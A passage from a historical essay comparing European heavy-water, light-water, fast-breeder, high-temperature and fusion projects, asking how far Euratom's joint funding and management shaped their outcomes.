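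If joint management ruined ORGEL, heavy-water reactors under national control should have done better. Several governments built one in the same period. Leny counted six main variants of the heavy-water reactor, and the six Euratom countries were working on four of them, cooled by carbon dioxide, organic liquid, boiling ordinary water and pressurised heavy water.

The table gives dates for the main European reactors, one reactor that Siemens exported and one Canadian reactor. Most of the dates come from the IAEA, and some may be wrong by a year or more, since the IAEA's list misdates the start of WR-1.

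| Reactor | Country | Coolant | Construction began | First power | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MZFR | West Germany | Heavy water | 1961 | 1966 | 1984 |
| EL-4 | France | Carbon dioxide | 1962 | 1967 | 1985 |
| Lucens | Switzerland | Carbon dioxide | 1962 | 1968 | 1969 |
| SGHWR | Britain | Boiling ordinary water | 1963 | 1968 | 1991 |
| Marviken | Sweden | Boiling heavy water | 1964 | Never | – |
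| Niederaichbach | West Germany | Carbon dioxide | 1966 | 1973 | 1974 |
| Atucha 1 | Argentina (Siemens) | Heavy water | 1968 | 1974 | Running in 2001 |
| Gentilly 1 | Canada | Boiling ordinary water | 1966 | 1971 | 1977 |
| Cirene | Italy | Boiling ordinary water | 1976 | Never | Abandoned 1988 |

France and West Germany, both members of Euratom, each paid for a heavy-water reactor cooled by carbon dioxide, and neither design reached the market. EL-4, at Brennilis in Brittany, produced electricity for about eighteen years, but France built no successor. The West German reactor, at Niederaichbach in Bavaria, closed the year after it started.

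MZFR, the multipurpose research reactor at Karlsruhe, did better, because Siemens used the experience to sell Argentina a 300-megawatt heavy-water station, Atucha 1. Resources notes that West Germany was the only European country to have sold a reactor outside Europe in the previous ten years. But the sale did not lead to a series. Argentina's next station, Embalse, was a Canadian CANDU. Work on a second Siemens reactor at Atucha began in 1979, and the IAEA's 2002 list still had no starting date for it.

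Italy had decided by late 1965 to build Cirene, but construction began only in 1976. Euratom's *Documentation attached to the Ninth General Report* (1966) classes it as a "fog-cooled" reactor, because its coolant was to be a mixture of steam and fine water droplets. Cirene was a national project, but Euratom helped with it, including with a test circuit in ESSOR. Italy had still not started the reactor up when its voters turned against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl accident.

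The SGHWR came closest to winning a large home market. The British hoped it would be competitive in sizes below 500 megawatts, which would suit countries whose electricity networks were too small for the very large American plants. In 1974 the British government chose a bigger version for the country's next power stations, but it cancelled the plan before building any, leaving the original plant at Winfrith as the only one.

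National control did help in one respect, because a government that wanted a prototype could get one built in the time Euratom spent preparing for one. France, West Germany and Britain each took eight or nine years to get from the start of design to a working power reactor (EL-4, MZFR and the SGHWR respectively). After nearly ten years, ORGEL had a test reactor and a design on paper. The comparison slightly overstates the national advantage, since the national plants were much smaller than the planned 250-megawatt ORGEL prototype, and MZFR in particular used more familiar materials.

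None of this produced customers. National backing got the reactors past the stage at which Euratom stopped, but most of them then faced the same market. Leny thought the many variants were part of the problem. By 1969, he wrote, people justified heavy-water reactors mainly as insurance in case uranium became much more expensive, enriched fuel became hard to get or fast breeders arrived late. Such insurance ought to be cheap, but the industry was paying for so many versions that none had much chance of succeeding in time.

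He also believed that the six countries, working together, could have brought more variants to the prototype stage for the same money and then used that experience to choose between them. That is plausible, because France and West Germany would not both have needed a carbon-dioxide-cooled plant. But a fairer competition among heavy-water reactors would only have picked the one best placed to compete with light water, and that reactor would still have needed buyers.

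### Why CANDU found a market

Canada's heavy-water programme did produce a commercial reactor. Physicists in Montreal, many of them from Britain, had already worked on heavy water and uranium during the Second World War. Canada then built three heavy-water research reactors at Chalk River, in 1945, 1947 and 1957. According to the IAEA, Canada continued with heavy-water reactors because they used what its engineers already knew and because its power stations could run on Canadian uranium without having it enriched abroad, at a time when every enrichment plant served mainly military purposes.

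France could have given similar reasons for its graphite reactors, but the Canadian programme differed in involving the developer, the manufacturer and the eventual customer from the beginning. In 1955 Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the government's nuclear company, agreed to build a small demonstration plant with Canadian General Electric and Ontario Hydro, the province's electricity company. The partners changed the design in 1957 from a single pressure vessel to pressure tubes, and the plant began operating in 1962.

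The customer then ordered a series without waiting for every result. A larger prototype at Douglas Point began producing power in 1967, but work on the first full-size station, Pickering, had started in 1966. Pickering's first four reactors entered service between 1971 and 1973. Ontario eventually had twenty CANDU power reactors at three stations: eight at Pickering, eight at Bruce and four at Darlington. ORGEL's managers never found a customer willing to take that risk. Euratom owned no power stations, so it could not promise to order a series itself.

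A series of reactors also justified investments that no single prototype could. From 1966 Canada had to build several plants to make heavy water, because its new power stations needed so much of it. A European series would have needed the same investment, and nobody would have made it without expecting many years of orders.

Canada backed a single design, CANDU, for its power stations in Ontario, but AECL also tried other designs. It built WR-1 and Gentilly 1, a plant in Quebec that was cooled by boiling ordinary water and closed after about six years. Canada could risk trying them because neither replaced the main design. After Gentilly 1 failed, Quebec's next reactor at the same site was a standard CANDU.

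Its success was also modest by American standards, despite a committed utility and decades of experience. The IAEA counts the Canadian type among the three that were internationally competitive at the end of the twentieth century, and Canada sold reactors to countries including South Korea, Romania and China. But at the beginning of 2001 the world had only 31 reactors cooled and moderated by heavy water, with 4.7 per cent of total nuclear capacity.

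### The light-water stations that Euratom supported

While it was developing ORGEL, Euratom also supported the rival American light-water reactor. In November 1958 it signed a cooperation agreement with the United States, under which the Americans offered loans and enriched fuel for power stations in the six member countries. Utilities built three large light-water plants under this programme, and Euratom contributed to all of them. Garigliano in Italy had a boiling-water reactor from General Electric, Gundremmingen in Bavaria had a reactor of the same type that AEG helped to build, and Chooz in the French Ardennes had a pressurised-water reactor based on Westinghouse's design.

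*The technological priorities of French nuclear power*, an article in the French physics magazine *Reflets de la Physique*, overstates Euratom's role in light-water technology when it describes the development and introduction of that technology as the focus of Euratom's activity from 1958. Euratom spent about 83 million u.a. of programme money on ORGEL and only small sums on its stakes in power stations. Most of the research behind the American reactors had taken place in the United States, at American expense. But Euratom's support came early, when European utilities had little experience of light-water reactors and the first buyers were taking the greatest risk.

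Chooz was itself an international project, with EDF and a Belgian electricity group, Centre et Sud, each paying half. Construction began in January 1962, and the reactor first sustained a chain reaction on 18 October 1966, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chooz A (Ardennes)*. It had a net capacity of 305 megawatts and supplied the grid from April 1967 until October 1991. The partners planned to spend about as much on the entire station as Euratom's programme spent on ORGEL, which never generated any electricity.

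This comparison is unfair to ORGEL as a research project, because the partners at Chooz were buying a reactor that others had already developed. But it does show that companies from different countries could build a nuclear power station together without great difficulty. EDF and Centre et Sud had agreed on what they wanted, split the cost evenly and expected to use the electricity themselves. They did not have to satisfy four other governments or find work for a new laboratory.

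The arrangement also gave EDF direct experience of an American-type reactor while the CEA was still defending French ones. By the time France reconsidered its choice of reactor, its national utility owned half of a working PWR.

### France gives up natural uranium

Resources reports that by 1968 light-water reactors made up most of the plants under construction in Sweden, West Germany and other western countries, despite all the work on alternatives. Even the French were considering light water, although it would make them depend on American fuel for some years. President de Gaulle, who had insisted on French independence in nuclear matters, left office in April 1969. Later that year France abandoned natural uranium for its future power stations because, according to CVCE, it had proved too expensive.

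De Gaulle's departure made the change politically easier, but the economic pressure had been building for years. France had its own uranium, a national utility able to order a series of reactors, and one main reactor type, which are almost all the conditions that might seem to explain CANDU's success. But the utility, EDF, no longer wanted to buy that type. EDF had to sell electricity at a reasonable price, and the graphite reactors had been a compromise from the beginning between that aim and producing plutonium, whereas Ontario Hydro had helped to develop CANDU for electricity alone.

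The dependence on American fuel also began to look less permanent. Late in 1968, reports suggested that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands would pool their knowledge of centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. Centrifuge plants could start small and expand, so the three countries would not need to pay for a huge plant at once. *Resources* expected their fuel to cost more than American fuel but thought the independence might be worth it. West Germany and the Netherlands belonged to Euratom, but they arranged the work outside it with Britain, which was not a member. An enrichment plant of their own would give Europeans much of the independence that had once justified natural-uranium reactors, and let them keep the cheaper light-water type.

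By 1 October 1969, utilities around the world had about 82,000 megawatts of light-water capacity in operation, under construction or on order, according to Leny and Orlowski. PWRs made up 48,000 megawatts of it and BWRs 34,000. CANDU had 6,000, and no other heavy-water type had a large market or was expected to get one. The Commission had closed ORGEL three months earlier. Anyone proposing to restart it would have had to convince a utility to pay more, or take a greater risk, for a reactor that nobody else was buying.

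Euratom did not get a new start after France's decision, though some people had thought the decision might help it. On 19 November 1969, Emanuele Gazzo, editor-in-chief of the news service Agence Europe, wrote an editorial, available on CVCE, under a headline announcing the end of the "war" between reactor systems. He hoped the members would now relaunch Euratom on a more European basis. Instead, the Joint Research Centre went without a new multi-year programme for more than three years, even though the members had largely stopped arguing about which power reactor to buy. Once the manufacturers had American licences, they could compete for orders without a common European design, and governments had less reason to pay Euratom to produce one.

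## Fast breeders: joint money in national laboratories

Light-water reactors won the orders of the 1960s, but most European engineers still expected fast breeders to replace them. No manufacturer yet had a commercial breeder to sell, so the six countries could in theory have developed one together without threatening an established national product. Euratom had run ORGEL as its own project in its own laboratory, but for breeders it paid part of the cost of national projects.

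### Why breeders seemed worth the trouble

A breeder makes its surplus of fissile material from uranium-238, which accounts for more than 99 per cent of natural uranium. Uranium-238 contributes little to the chain reaction in an ordinary reactor, but it turns into plutonium after capturing a neutron, and plutonium splits easily. The breeding ratio is the number of new fissile atoms for each one used up. Roughly,

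breeding ratio = η − 1 − losses

As in the ORGEL calculation, η is the number of neutrons released for each one the fuel absorbs. One of these has to keep the reaction going, some leak out or are absorbed by the steel and coolant, and the rest can make plutonium. In its annual report of March 1964, the Euratom Commission put the ratio of fissile atoms made to fissile atoms consumed at 0.5 to 0.9 for reactors that use slow neutrons. Plutonium releases more neutrons per absorption when the incoming neutrons are fast, which can push the ratio above 1, so a breeder has no moderator to slow them.

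The Commission expected breeders to use almost all of their uranium. It hoped for industrial-scale prototypes by about 1972 and large power stations by about 1980.

It also thought breeders harder to develop than any other type. A core of one cubic metre would produce 500 to 800 megawatts of heat, and designers could not cool it with water because water would slow the neutrons down. Most chose liquid sodium, which removes heat very well but burns in air and reacts violently with water. The fuel also had to survive long exposure to intense radiation. Metal fuel seemed unable to do so, and the ceramic fuels that might replace it shifted the neutrons to energies at which physicists knew little about how nuclei behave.

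### What Euratom paid for, and on what terms

Euratom signed breeder association contracts with the French CEA in June 1962, the West German research centre at Karlsruhe in May 1963, and Italy's nuclear committee, the CNEN, at the end of 1963. According to the Commission, these three associations covered all the breeder research in the six countries. Under the usual association terms, the national bodies kept their own sites and staff, while Euratom sent some of its people and shared in the cost, management and results. A liaison group was supposed to coordinate the three programmes, but Italy signed so late that the group could not meet before 1964.

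The Euratom Commission's *Communiqué from the spokesman of the EAEC Commission (Brussels, 25 May 1964)* gives the sums. Euratom was to provide 73 million dollars, or about 37 per cent, of the roughly 200 million that it and its partners would spend on breeders from 1963 to 1967. This share was close to the 40 per cent it paid on average in associations of all kinds, and the 73 million was more than the 57 million originally allotted to ORGEL in the same five-year programme. The American AEC expected to spend about as much on breeders over those years as Euratom and its partners together, so the Europeans were not short of money by American standards.

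The partners also needed plutonium, and only the United States and Britain could supply enough of it. When Euratom drew up its budget in 1962, it hoped to lease plutonium for long periods, but by early 1964 it was clear that Euratom would have to buy it. Euratom agreed to negotiate the purchase of about 350 kilograms from the AEC at the American domestic price. The AEC would also lease it enriched uranium at 4.75 per cent a year. In May 1963, the Euratom–CEA association bought 45 kilograms of plutonium from Britain for Rapsodie, the small test reactor that the CEA was building at Cadarache in Provence. This was half of what the first core needed, and the association planned to buy the other half from Britain too.

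Plutonium was probably Euratom's most distinctive contribution at Karlsruhe. Marth (1994), in *The SNR 300 Fast Breeder in the Ups and Downs*, reports that the centre set up its breeder project in April 1960 and estimated the total cost at 200 million marks, about 50 million dollars. The estimate included SNEAK, the main facility Euratom later helped to pay for, but not the plutonium. Karlsruhe had therefore planned SNEAK and secured official approval for the project at least two years before Euratom joined, so joint money did not start the work, though it may have made it faster or larger.

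Under the same deal, Euratom and the Americans agreed to exchange information for ten years, in enough detail for either to design, build and operate a breeder. Euratom thus had wide access to both American and European results. But it could not have used those results to build a reactor without the people who had learned to handle sodium and plutonium, and most of them worked for the national laboratories.

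The contracts didn't require the laboratories to agree on a design either. Cadarache chose sodium cooling from the start, while Karlsruhe was to compare sodium, gas and steam until 1966 before choosing one. Both contracts were supposed to lead to a prototype. In 1964 Euratom extended the French contract to include a prototype of about 100 megawatts and studies for plants of 500 and 1,000 megawatts. Euratom was now helping two laboratories prepare for two different prototypes, and nothing in the arrangement would make the laboratories settle on one.

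### Rapsodie, Masurca and SNEAK

The CEA had been experimenting with sodium since 1953, nine years before its contract with Euratom. It designed Rapsodie to produce 20 megawatts of heat and no electricity. The reactor was meant to prove the sodium technology, provide experience with plutonium fuel and test fuel for larger reactors. Before assembling Rapsodie, engineers built a full-size model of the vessel and a working copy of one of the reactor's two cooling circuits.

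Rapsodie first sustained a chain reaction in 1967. *The Story of the European Fast Reactor Cooperation* (Marth, 1993), by an engineer who had worked on the European breeder projects, describes its later history. Three years after startup, the CEA raised the power from 24 megawatts to 40 to test materials faster. The reactor ran for nearly fifteen years, the equivalent of more than 2,700 days at full power. Near the end, its operators simulated a complete power failure without dropping the safety rods, and the reactor shut itself down. The CEA decided to close it in 1983, after a tiny sodium leak and a larger nitrogen leak.

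Masurca at Cadarache and SNEAK at Karlsruhe were very low-power critical assemblies, which did for breeders what ECO did for ORGEL. At Masurca, physicists filled steel tubes with small plates of fuel and other materials, in the proportions of the reactor they wanted to study, and measured how the neutrons behaved at no more than 100 watts. An assembly uses up almost no fuel at that power, so the same plutonium can be reused in one experiment after another. The two laboratories chose fuel shapes that let them exchange plutonium.

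The assemblies also complemented each other. Masurca could hold a core of up to 5,000 litres, the size expected in a power station of about 500 megawatts. SNEAK was limited to 2,000 litres but was better suited to the oxide fuel that Karlsruhe preferred. Karlsruhe began building it in November 1963, and ATOMICA (2009), a Japanese encyclopedia of nuclear energy, dates its installation to 1966. Through the Karlsruhe association, Euratom also took part in SEFOR, a test reactor in Arkansas built to measure the Doppler effect, by which uranium-238 captures more neutrons as it heats up and so slows a runaway reaction.

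These facilities did much better than ORGEL's. Euratom signed the Rapsodie contract four months before it decided to build ESSOR, and both reactors first sustained a chain reaction in 1967. But ESSOR lacked a crew and never ran an ORGEL experiment. The CEA already employed people who could operate Rapsodie, whereas Euratom had to recruit staff for its laboratory at Ispra while developing a reactor there. The CEA used Rapsodie to test fuel for its own next reactor.

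Association contracts only partly explain the difference. The CEA was an experienced organisation with a national budget, and might well have built Rapsodie on its own. ORGEL had none of these advantages at the start. The breeder associations are therefore good evidence that joint money can help a capable laboratory. They are weaker evidence about whether ORGEL would have succeeded as an association, since no national laboratory was developing its design.

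Paying for part of a national laboratory also did little to make its facilities common property. Marth notes that Karlsruhe's breeder programme tested fuel in the Rapsodie reactor "for a fee", although Euratom had helped to finance both the programme and the reactor.

### Phénix and SNR-300

In late 1968 the CEA began building Phénix, a 250-megawatt breeder power station, at Marcoule on the Rhône. The CEA used what it had learned from Rapsodie, and no other country shared in the project. Phénix first sustained a chain reaction in August 1973 and was supplying electricity at its rated power by April 1974. Construction cost 620 million francs without the fuel, less than 10 per cent over the estimate. That is between about 110 and 145 million dollars, depending on which year's exchange rate is used, and roughly what Euratom had spent on ORGEL without getting a prototype.

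Phénix averaged almost 60 per cent of its possible output from 1974 to 1984, which Marth considers surprisingly high for a prototype. It had serious faults, including leaking heat exchangers in 1976 and four sodium-water reactions in 1982–83, but its designers had divided the steam generators into modules that were quick to repair. It remained in service until 2009.

West Germany planned its prototype, SNR-300, with Belgium and the Netherlands. From 1966 the German firm Interatom led the design, with Belgonucléaire and the Dutch company Neratoom. A group of electricity companies from the three countries, led by the German utility RWE, ordered the plant in 1972. Construction began in 1973 at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, when Phénix was almost finished.

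Interatom and the French company GAAA had been partners on ESSOR and the ORGEL prototype design, but now GAAA was the architect-engineer for Phénix and Interatom led the rival project. The two firms could evidently work together when a public customer paid them to, but their collaboration did not lead to a common product.

The builders of SNR-300 finished it in 1985, six years after the date in the delivery contract, but it never ran. The party governing the state of North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power, and the plant did not get a start-up permit. The partners abandoned it in March 1991.

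SNR-300's failure is weak evidence against multinational projects, because most of the causes Marth describes were German. The plant had to go through the same licensing procedure as a commercial light-water station, with repeated inquiries and court cases. A purely German SNR-300 would have needed a permit from the same state government. French breeders, by contrast, had public support for a long time. Germany also started later, because the Allies had banned it from nuclear work until 1955.

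### Commercial stakes or the end of joint funding

Wolf Häfele, who led the Karlsruhe project, wrote in October 1967 that its association with Euratom would last until the end of that year (Häfele 1967, in *The German Fast Breeder Program*). Euratom's second five-year programme expired at the same time, and France started building Phénix about a year later. The partners had begun to separate well before 1967, so the end of joint funding does not fully explain why they built separate prototypes.

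German caution about joint development predated the association. In February 1961, a committee of government advisers approved the Karlsruhe project but warned against transferring the work to an international level too soon. Wirtz, who had headed the institute where the project started, writes in *Fast Reactor Development in Germany* (1972) that Karlsruhe aimed at an economical, commercial power plant "from the very beginning".

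The Dutch were also looking for other partners while they were taking Euratom's money. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Internationale projecten*, a chronicle of Dutch nuclear policy, records a three-year association under which Euratom paid 40 per cent of the cost of the country's breeder research. It began on 1 January, apparently in 1965. Three weeks later a Dutch advisory body urged the government to work directly with the Germans. Euratom's contracts may even have helped bring the Dutch and Germans together, since Euratom linked its Dutch and Belgian breeder associations to the one at Karlsruhe.

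In May 1965 France, West Germany and Belgium told the Council that fast reactors should be among Euratom's priorities. A year later, when Euratom's programme still had more than a year and a half to run, senior German, Belgian and Dutch officials met informally at Bad Godesberg, near Bonn, to discuss a joint breeder project of their own. Kernenergie in Nederland reports that the Germans wanted to limit the influence of Euratom, and interprets this as meaning the influence of France.

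This meeting is the best evidence that the lapse did not cause the split. The Germans certainly had a strong commercial motive. France was about one reactor ahead of Germany, so a common prototype in the late 1960s would probably have followed the French design, and German firms would have had to start as junior partners. The Germans may also have had political reasons for keeping France at a distance, which the meeting does not rule out.

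The two programmes were also on different schedules. The CEA had chosen sodium and was ready to build in 1968, but the Germans did not give up steam cooling until nearly 1969. To share a prototype, France would have had to wait for the Germans or persuade them to accept sodium before they had finished comparing coolants. A new Euratom programme in January 1968 would not have solved this problem.

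The end of joint funding did harm the cooperation in other ways. According to the abstract of *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom*, a paper on the French and Italian nuclear industries, the Commission tried until 1969 to build a 1,000-megawatt breeder as a Community project. The project had little chance without a multi-year programme. Phénix, a quarter of that size, cost more than twice Euratom's entire research budget for 1969.

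The lapse probably also explains why joint research suffered along with the plans for a common prototype. Measurements of nuclear data and exchanges of plutonium between Masurca and SNEAK helped both sides, and neither had to give up its own reactor to take part. Yet Marth dates the start of the later cooperation between the French, German and Italian research organisations to 1977, ten years after the Karlsruhe contract expired. The split over prototypes therefore began with national and commercial interests while Euratom was still paying. The end of its programme then removed the money and the framework for research that the two sides could have continued to share.

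### Superphénix and the return of shared ownership

Electricity companies started the next joint breeder project. In 1970 EDF, RWE and the Italian utility ENEL began discussing joint purchases of large breeders, and in July 1971 they signed a letter of intent for two. They did not reach a final agreement until 28 December 1973, mainly because EDF and ENEL were state-owned and needed government permission to set up international companies under private law. The agreement covered two stations of 1,200 megawatts each, Superphénix in France and SNR-2 in West Germany, with a separate company to own each.

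| Utility | Share of Superphénix, % | Share of SNR-2, % |
|---|---|---|
| EDF | 51 | 16 |
| ENEL | 33 | 33 |
| RWE | 16 | 51 |

Euratom had been unable to choose between two reactor designs, and the utilities avoided the choice by planning one of each. Superphénix, like Phénix, would have its core, pumps and first heat exchangers in a single pool of sodium. SNR-2 would have them in separate vessels connected by pipes, as German engineers preferred. The host country's utility held a majority in each company, so it could decide without unanimity, and the other two gained experience of both designs for a minority share of the cost.

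Manufacturers remained more divided than their customers. The German reactor builders wanted to join the group supplying Superphénix but were left out, partly because the French were hesitant and partly because RWE did not want a single European supplier. "All we want is competition," said Heinrich Mandel of RWE's executive board. But RWE did secure 16 per cent of all Superphénix deliveries for German suppliers, equal to its ownership share. This was fair return in a commercial contract, although German firms never used the full amount.

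Germany never carried out its half of the plan. RWE could not sensibly start SNR-2 before it had experience with SNR-300, which was repeatedly delayed. By the late 1980s the partners had moved on to a joint 1,500-megawatt design, the European Fast Reactor, with British participation. They worked on it from 1988 until 1993, but the governments and then the utilities withdrew, and the reactor was never built.

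Superphénix began supplying electricity in 1986 but was out of service for long periods, and in 1997 the French government announced that it would close the plant. Through their agreement, the utilities had built a large joint reactor, which Euratom never managed, but it did not lead to a series. By then uranium was cheap, and light-water reactors produced electricity more cheaply than any breeder could, national or joint.

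## Dragon, JET and CERN: joint projects that reached their technical goals

Most of the joint projects described so far fell short of what their sponsors wanted, but three others met their technical goals. Dragon was a high-temperature reactor in southern England, JET (the Joint European Torus) was a fusion experiment near Oxford, and CERN is the particle-physics laboratory at Geneva. Euratom helped pay for Dragon and JET under the same treaty that governed ORGEL. The usual explanation for such successes is that governments will share research as long as none of them expects to sell the results soon. That fits CERN well and JET fairly well, but Dragon's partners hoped it would lead to power stations.

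### Dragon at Winfrith

Twelve countries started Dragon in 1959 under the nuclear agency of the organisation now called the OECD. Six of them took part through Euratom, one of the project's seven signatories. The United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) operated the reactor for the partners at its Winfrith research site in Dorset. Dragon therefore had an experienced host from the start, whereas ORGEL's managers had to wait for a laboratory.

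Britain was an unlikely host because the UKAEA wanted to concentrate on its national programme and opposed joining Euratom. According to Elli's *A politically-tinted rationality*, Britain joined the agency's projects because the Foreign Office wanted a gesture of solidarity during negotiations for a European free-trade area. Elli's example is the Halden reactor in Norway, but the same motive may have helped Dragon.

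Dragon produced 20 megawatts of heat and no electricity. Its coolant was helium, a gas that does not react with the fuel or the graphite moderator even when very hot. The fuel consisted of tiny pellets, each with a ceramic coating to hold in the radioactive products, which the makers mixed with graphite and pressed into blocks. This let the reactor heat its gas to 750 °C. Hotter gas makes a power station more efficient, because the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

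maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. If the engine gives off its waste heat at 30 °C, the limit is 70 per cent for gas at 750 °C and 47 per cent for water at 300 °C, which is roughly the temperature in a light-water reactor. Real power stations fall well short of these limits, but the hotter reactor keeps an advantage.

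According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Dragon Project*, the reactor ran successfully from 1966 to 1975, and the project showed that higher efficiency, better use of uranium, greater safety and lower costs were achievable in principle. The agency sponsored the project, so it is not a neutral judge, but Nuclear Engineering International's *Dragon reactor dismantling roars* reports that people at the time regarded Dragon as one of Europe's most successful collaborations in applied science. The claim about costs is the weakest, because Dragon generated no electricity and so could not show what electricity from such a reactor would cost.

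Dragon's whole budget was £47.3 million. Leny and Orlowski's lower estimate of its cost over the first eleven years, to March 1970, was about £31 million. Britain contributed about £20.7 million of the budget, or 44 per cent, and Euratom and the other signatories paid the rest. According to a ministerial answer to the British Parliament (Hansard, 1975), Britain's nuclear authority, the UKAEA, recovered £25.5 million from the project for its services. That was more than half of the joint budget, and Britain was also to keep the facilities free of charge at the end. On a strict view of fair return, the other partners had good reason to complain, but they extended the project five times. Presumably they cared more about learning how high-temperature fuel behaved, knowledge they could use in their own programmes.

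### How Dragon closed

The last agreement ran until 31 March 1976. In April 1975 Dragon's board proposed another five years, but Britain had lost interest. Its government had accepted advice in July 1974 that it could not afford a substantial effort on high-temperature reactors while it was finishing its AGRs, launching the SGHWR and working on fast breeders. Ministers told Parliament in October 1975 that the electricity boards had no place for a high-temperature reactor in their plans (Hansard 1975), so Dragon had no customer in its host country.

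The energy secretary, Tony Benn, described the final months in a letter to a European Parliament committee that had protested against the closure (Hansard, 1976). Inflation was using up the project's money, and staff on loan from other laboratories were entitled to three months' notice, so the partners had to decide well before the agreement expired. In September 1975 Britain offered to keep paying its existing share until June 1976 if the others did the same. The West Germans asked for an extension to the end of December. Britain agreed, on condition that new financial arrangements were clearly in prospect by March, but the member states' permanent representatives in Brussels rejected the deal. Benn concluded that none of the partners would pay substantially more to make up for a smaller British contribution, although some had a much greater interest in the reactor.

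Benn gave only the British side, and a government that wanted to leave had reason to blame its partners. But Dragon had cost only about £3 million a year on average, so the remaining partners could have afforded to keep it open if they had wanted to. By then several countries had their own experience with high-temperature reactors. West Germany had been running a small one at Jülich since the late 1960s, and the American company General Atomics had designed a larger one at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, which supplied electricity until 1974. No country went on to build a commercial series, though China now operates a power station with two helium-cooled reactors.

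West Germany had opposed ORGEL, but in 1975 its delegation was trying to keep Dragon going, probably because Dragon tested fuel and materials that German designers could use.

### The attempt to organise fusion around CERN

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse readily only at temperatures above about 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles, and magnetic fields can keep it away from the walls of its container. In the 1950s nobody could hold a plasma steady long enough.

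Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had begun fusion research in secret because of its connection with the hydrogen bomb. They released much of it at a conference in Geneva in September 1958. By then France and Italy were already trying to organise a European effort. On 31 May 1958 Guéron met CERN's director-general, Cornelis Bakker, and John Adams, the British engineer who was building its main accelerator. They planned a joint study group on fusion, with Euratom paying two-thirds of the cost and CERN one-third. According to Curli (2022), in *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion*, CERN's managers were interested partly because they feared losing their engineers once the accelerator was finished.

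CERN's members outside Euratom opposed the plan. Switzerland and Sweden worried that the public would connect CERN with the hydrogen bomb. Britain was well ahead of its neighbours in fusion and did not want to share with them its knowledge or its privileged arrangements with the United States. A few days after CERN's Council settled the matter, Britain and the United States signed an agreement that restored their cooperation on nuclear weapons.

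The Council set up its own study group and let Euratom send observers. The group met three times between September 1958 and March 1959. It found that Europe had 210 scientific staff working on fusion and operating costs of 6.7 million dollars, while the United States had 288 staff and costs of 28.7 million dollars, about three times as much per scientist. The group still did not recommend a joint laboratory, and CERN's leaders decided that the organisation should stay out of a field with commercial and military importance. In August 1959 Adams, who had chaired the group, became director-designate of a new British fusion laboratory at Culham, near Oxford. He kept the group going as an informal network until about 1964.

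### Euratom's fusion associations

Euratom also decided against a fusion laboratory of its own, because it expected the members to quarrel over one. Instead, Donato Palumbo, who ran its fusion programme from 1958 to 1986, negotiated association contracts with national laboratories, a form that Euratom later used for breeder reactors. There were five by 1962, two of them in West Germany. The table compares each country's share of the fusion money with its contribution to Euratom's research budget.

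| Country | Euratom's share of the association's cost, 1963, % | Share of fusion money received, 1963–64, % | Contribution to research budget, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 54 | 51 | 30 |
| West Germany | 33 at Garching, 40 at Jülich | 29 | 30 |
| Italy | 60 | 14 | 23 |
| Netherlands | 40 | 5 | 6.9 |

France gained the most from Euratom's fusion programme, and in June 1964 Italy's nuclear committee complained that this was unfair. The rest of Euratom had the same trouble over fair return. The complaint did not break up the fusion programme, perhaps because the sums were small. In 1959 Euratom planned to spend 5 per cent of its budget on fusion.

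Joint money influenced these laboratories more than it did the breeder centre at Karlsruhe, which had planned its work before Euratom arrived. The CEA had hardly begun fusion research when it signed its contract in 1959, so the first French programme took shape under it. Euratom paid 75 per cent at first, and the staff grew from 61 to 150 in two years.

Negotiations with the West Germans were much harder. The physicist Werner Heisenberg, who was planning the laboratory at Garching near Munich, thought France had too much influence over Euratom. He insisted on independence and got most of what he wanted. Euratom paid a third of the costs and could supply no more than a third of the staff, while the German institute controlled publications and owned the patents. In September 1963 Heisenberg told Euratom's president that the collaboration had been very fruitful for both sides and that a cut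 in Euratom's support would badly harm German fusion research. Curli suggests that this experience may have contributed to Heisenberg's later support for European integration.

Palumbo coordinated the programme through a liaison group and a committee of the laboratories' directors, who compared results and adjusted their plans. An official report of May 1968 counted 465 fusion researchers in the six countries, almost as many as in the United States, and put the Community's share of the world's effort at about 20 per cent, up from 7.5 per cent in 1959. The directors helped to write that report, so they were praising their own work, but the growth in staff is credible.

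Fusion also survived the crisis that ended ORGEL. All the member governments wanted it to continue, including France, which was trying to cut most of Euratom's other work. Curli's explanation is that fusion was far from industrial use and that governments had political reasons to save at least one part of a European nuclear programme.

### The quarrel over JET's site

In 1968 Soviet physicists reported much better results from the tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber surrounded by magnetic coils. A strong electric current runs through the plasma inside, heating it and creating a magnetic field that helps to confine it. Physicists needed larger machines to get closer to the conditions in a power reactor. In June 1970 Bas Pease of Culham suggested a twenty-year plan that included a large European experiment. Britain had refused a joint programme twelve years earlier, but the UKAEA now thought closer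 cooperation important because the next generation of equipment would be so large.

*The Joint European Torus* (Sheffield, 1983) describes, for an American audience considering joint projects of its own, what followed. A multinational team under the French engineer Paul-Henri Rebut started work at Culham in September 1973 and finished the basic design in 1975. The governments then spent more than two years arguing about where to build JET and how to manage it.

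A committee assessed six sites for JET on power supply, ability to handle radioactive material, supporting facilities and living conditions. Ispra scored higher than Culham on three criteria and the same on the fourth. The Commission proposed Ispra and Italy insisted on it, but Britain, France and West Germany opposed it. The permanent representatives in Brussels then preferred a site with an existing large fusion laboratory, which counted against Ispra and favoured Culham, Garching and Jülich. Sheffield notes the opposing argument that JET's staff would have made a strong laboratory anywhere, as CERN's had.

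The association contracts protected the rest of the research from this dispute. In February 1976 the Council approved the fusion programme for 1976–80 without JET, and that November it released the money for the last four years, according to Hansard (1977). The laboratories could therefore keep working while ministers argued, which Ispra had been unable to do on ORGEL. JET itself came close to collapse. In February 1977 a member of the British Parliament asked for a British-based programme at Culham instead, according to Hansard (1977), and in March the partners began planning to wind JET down.

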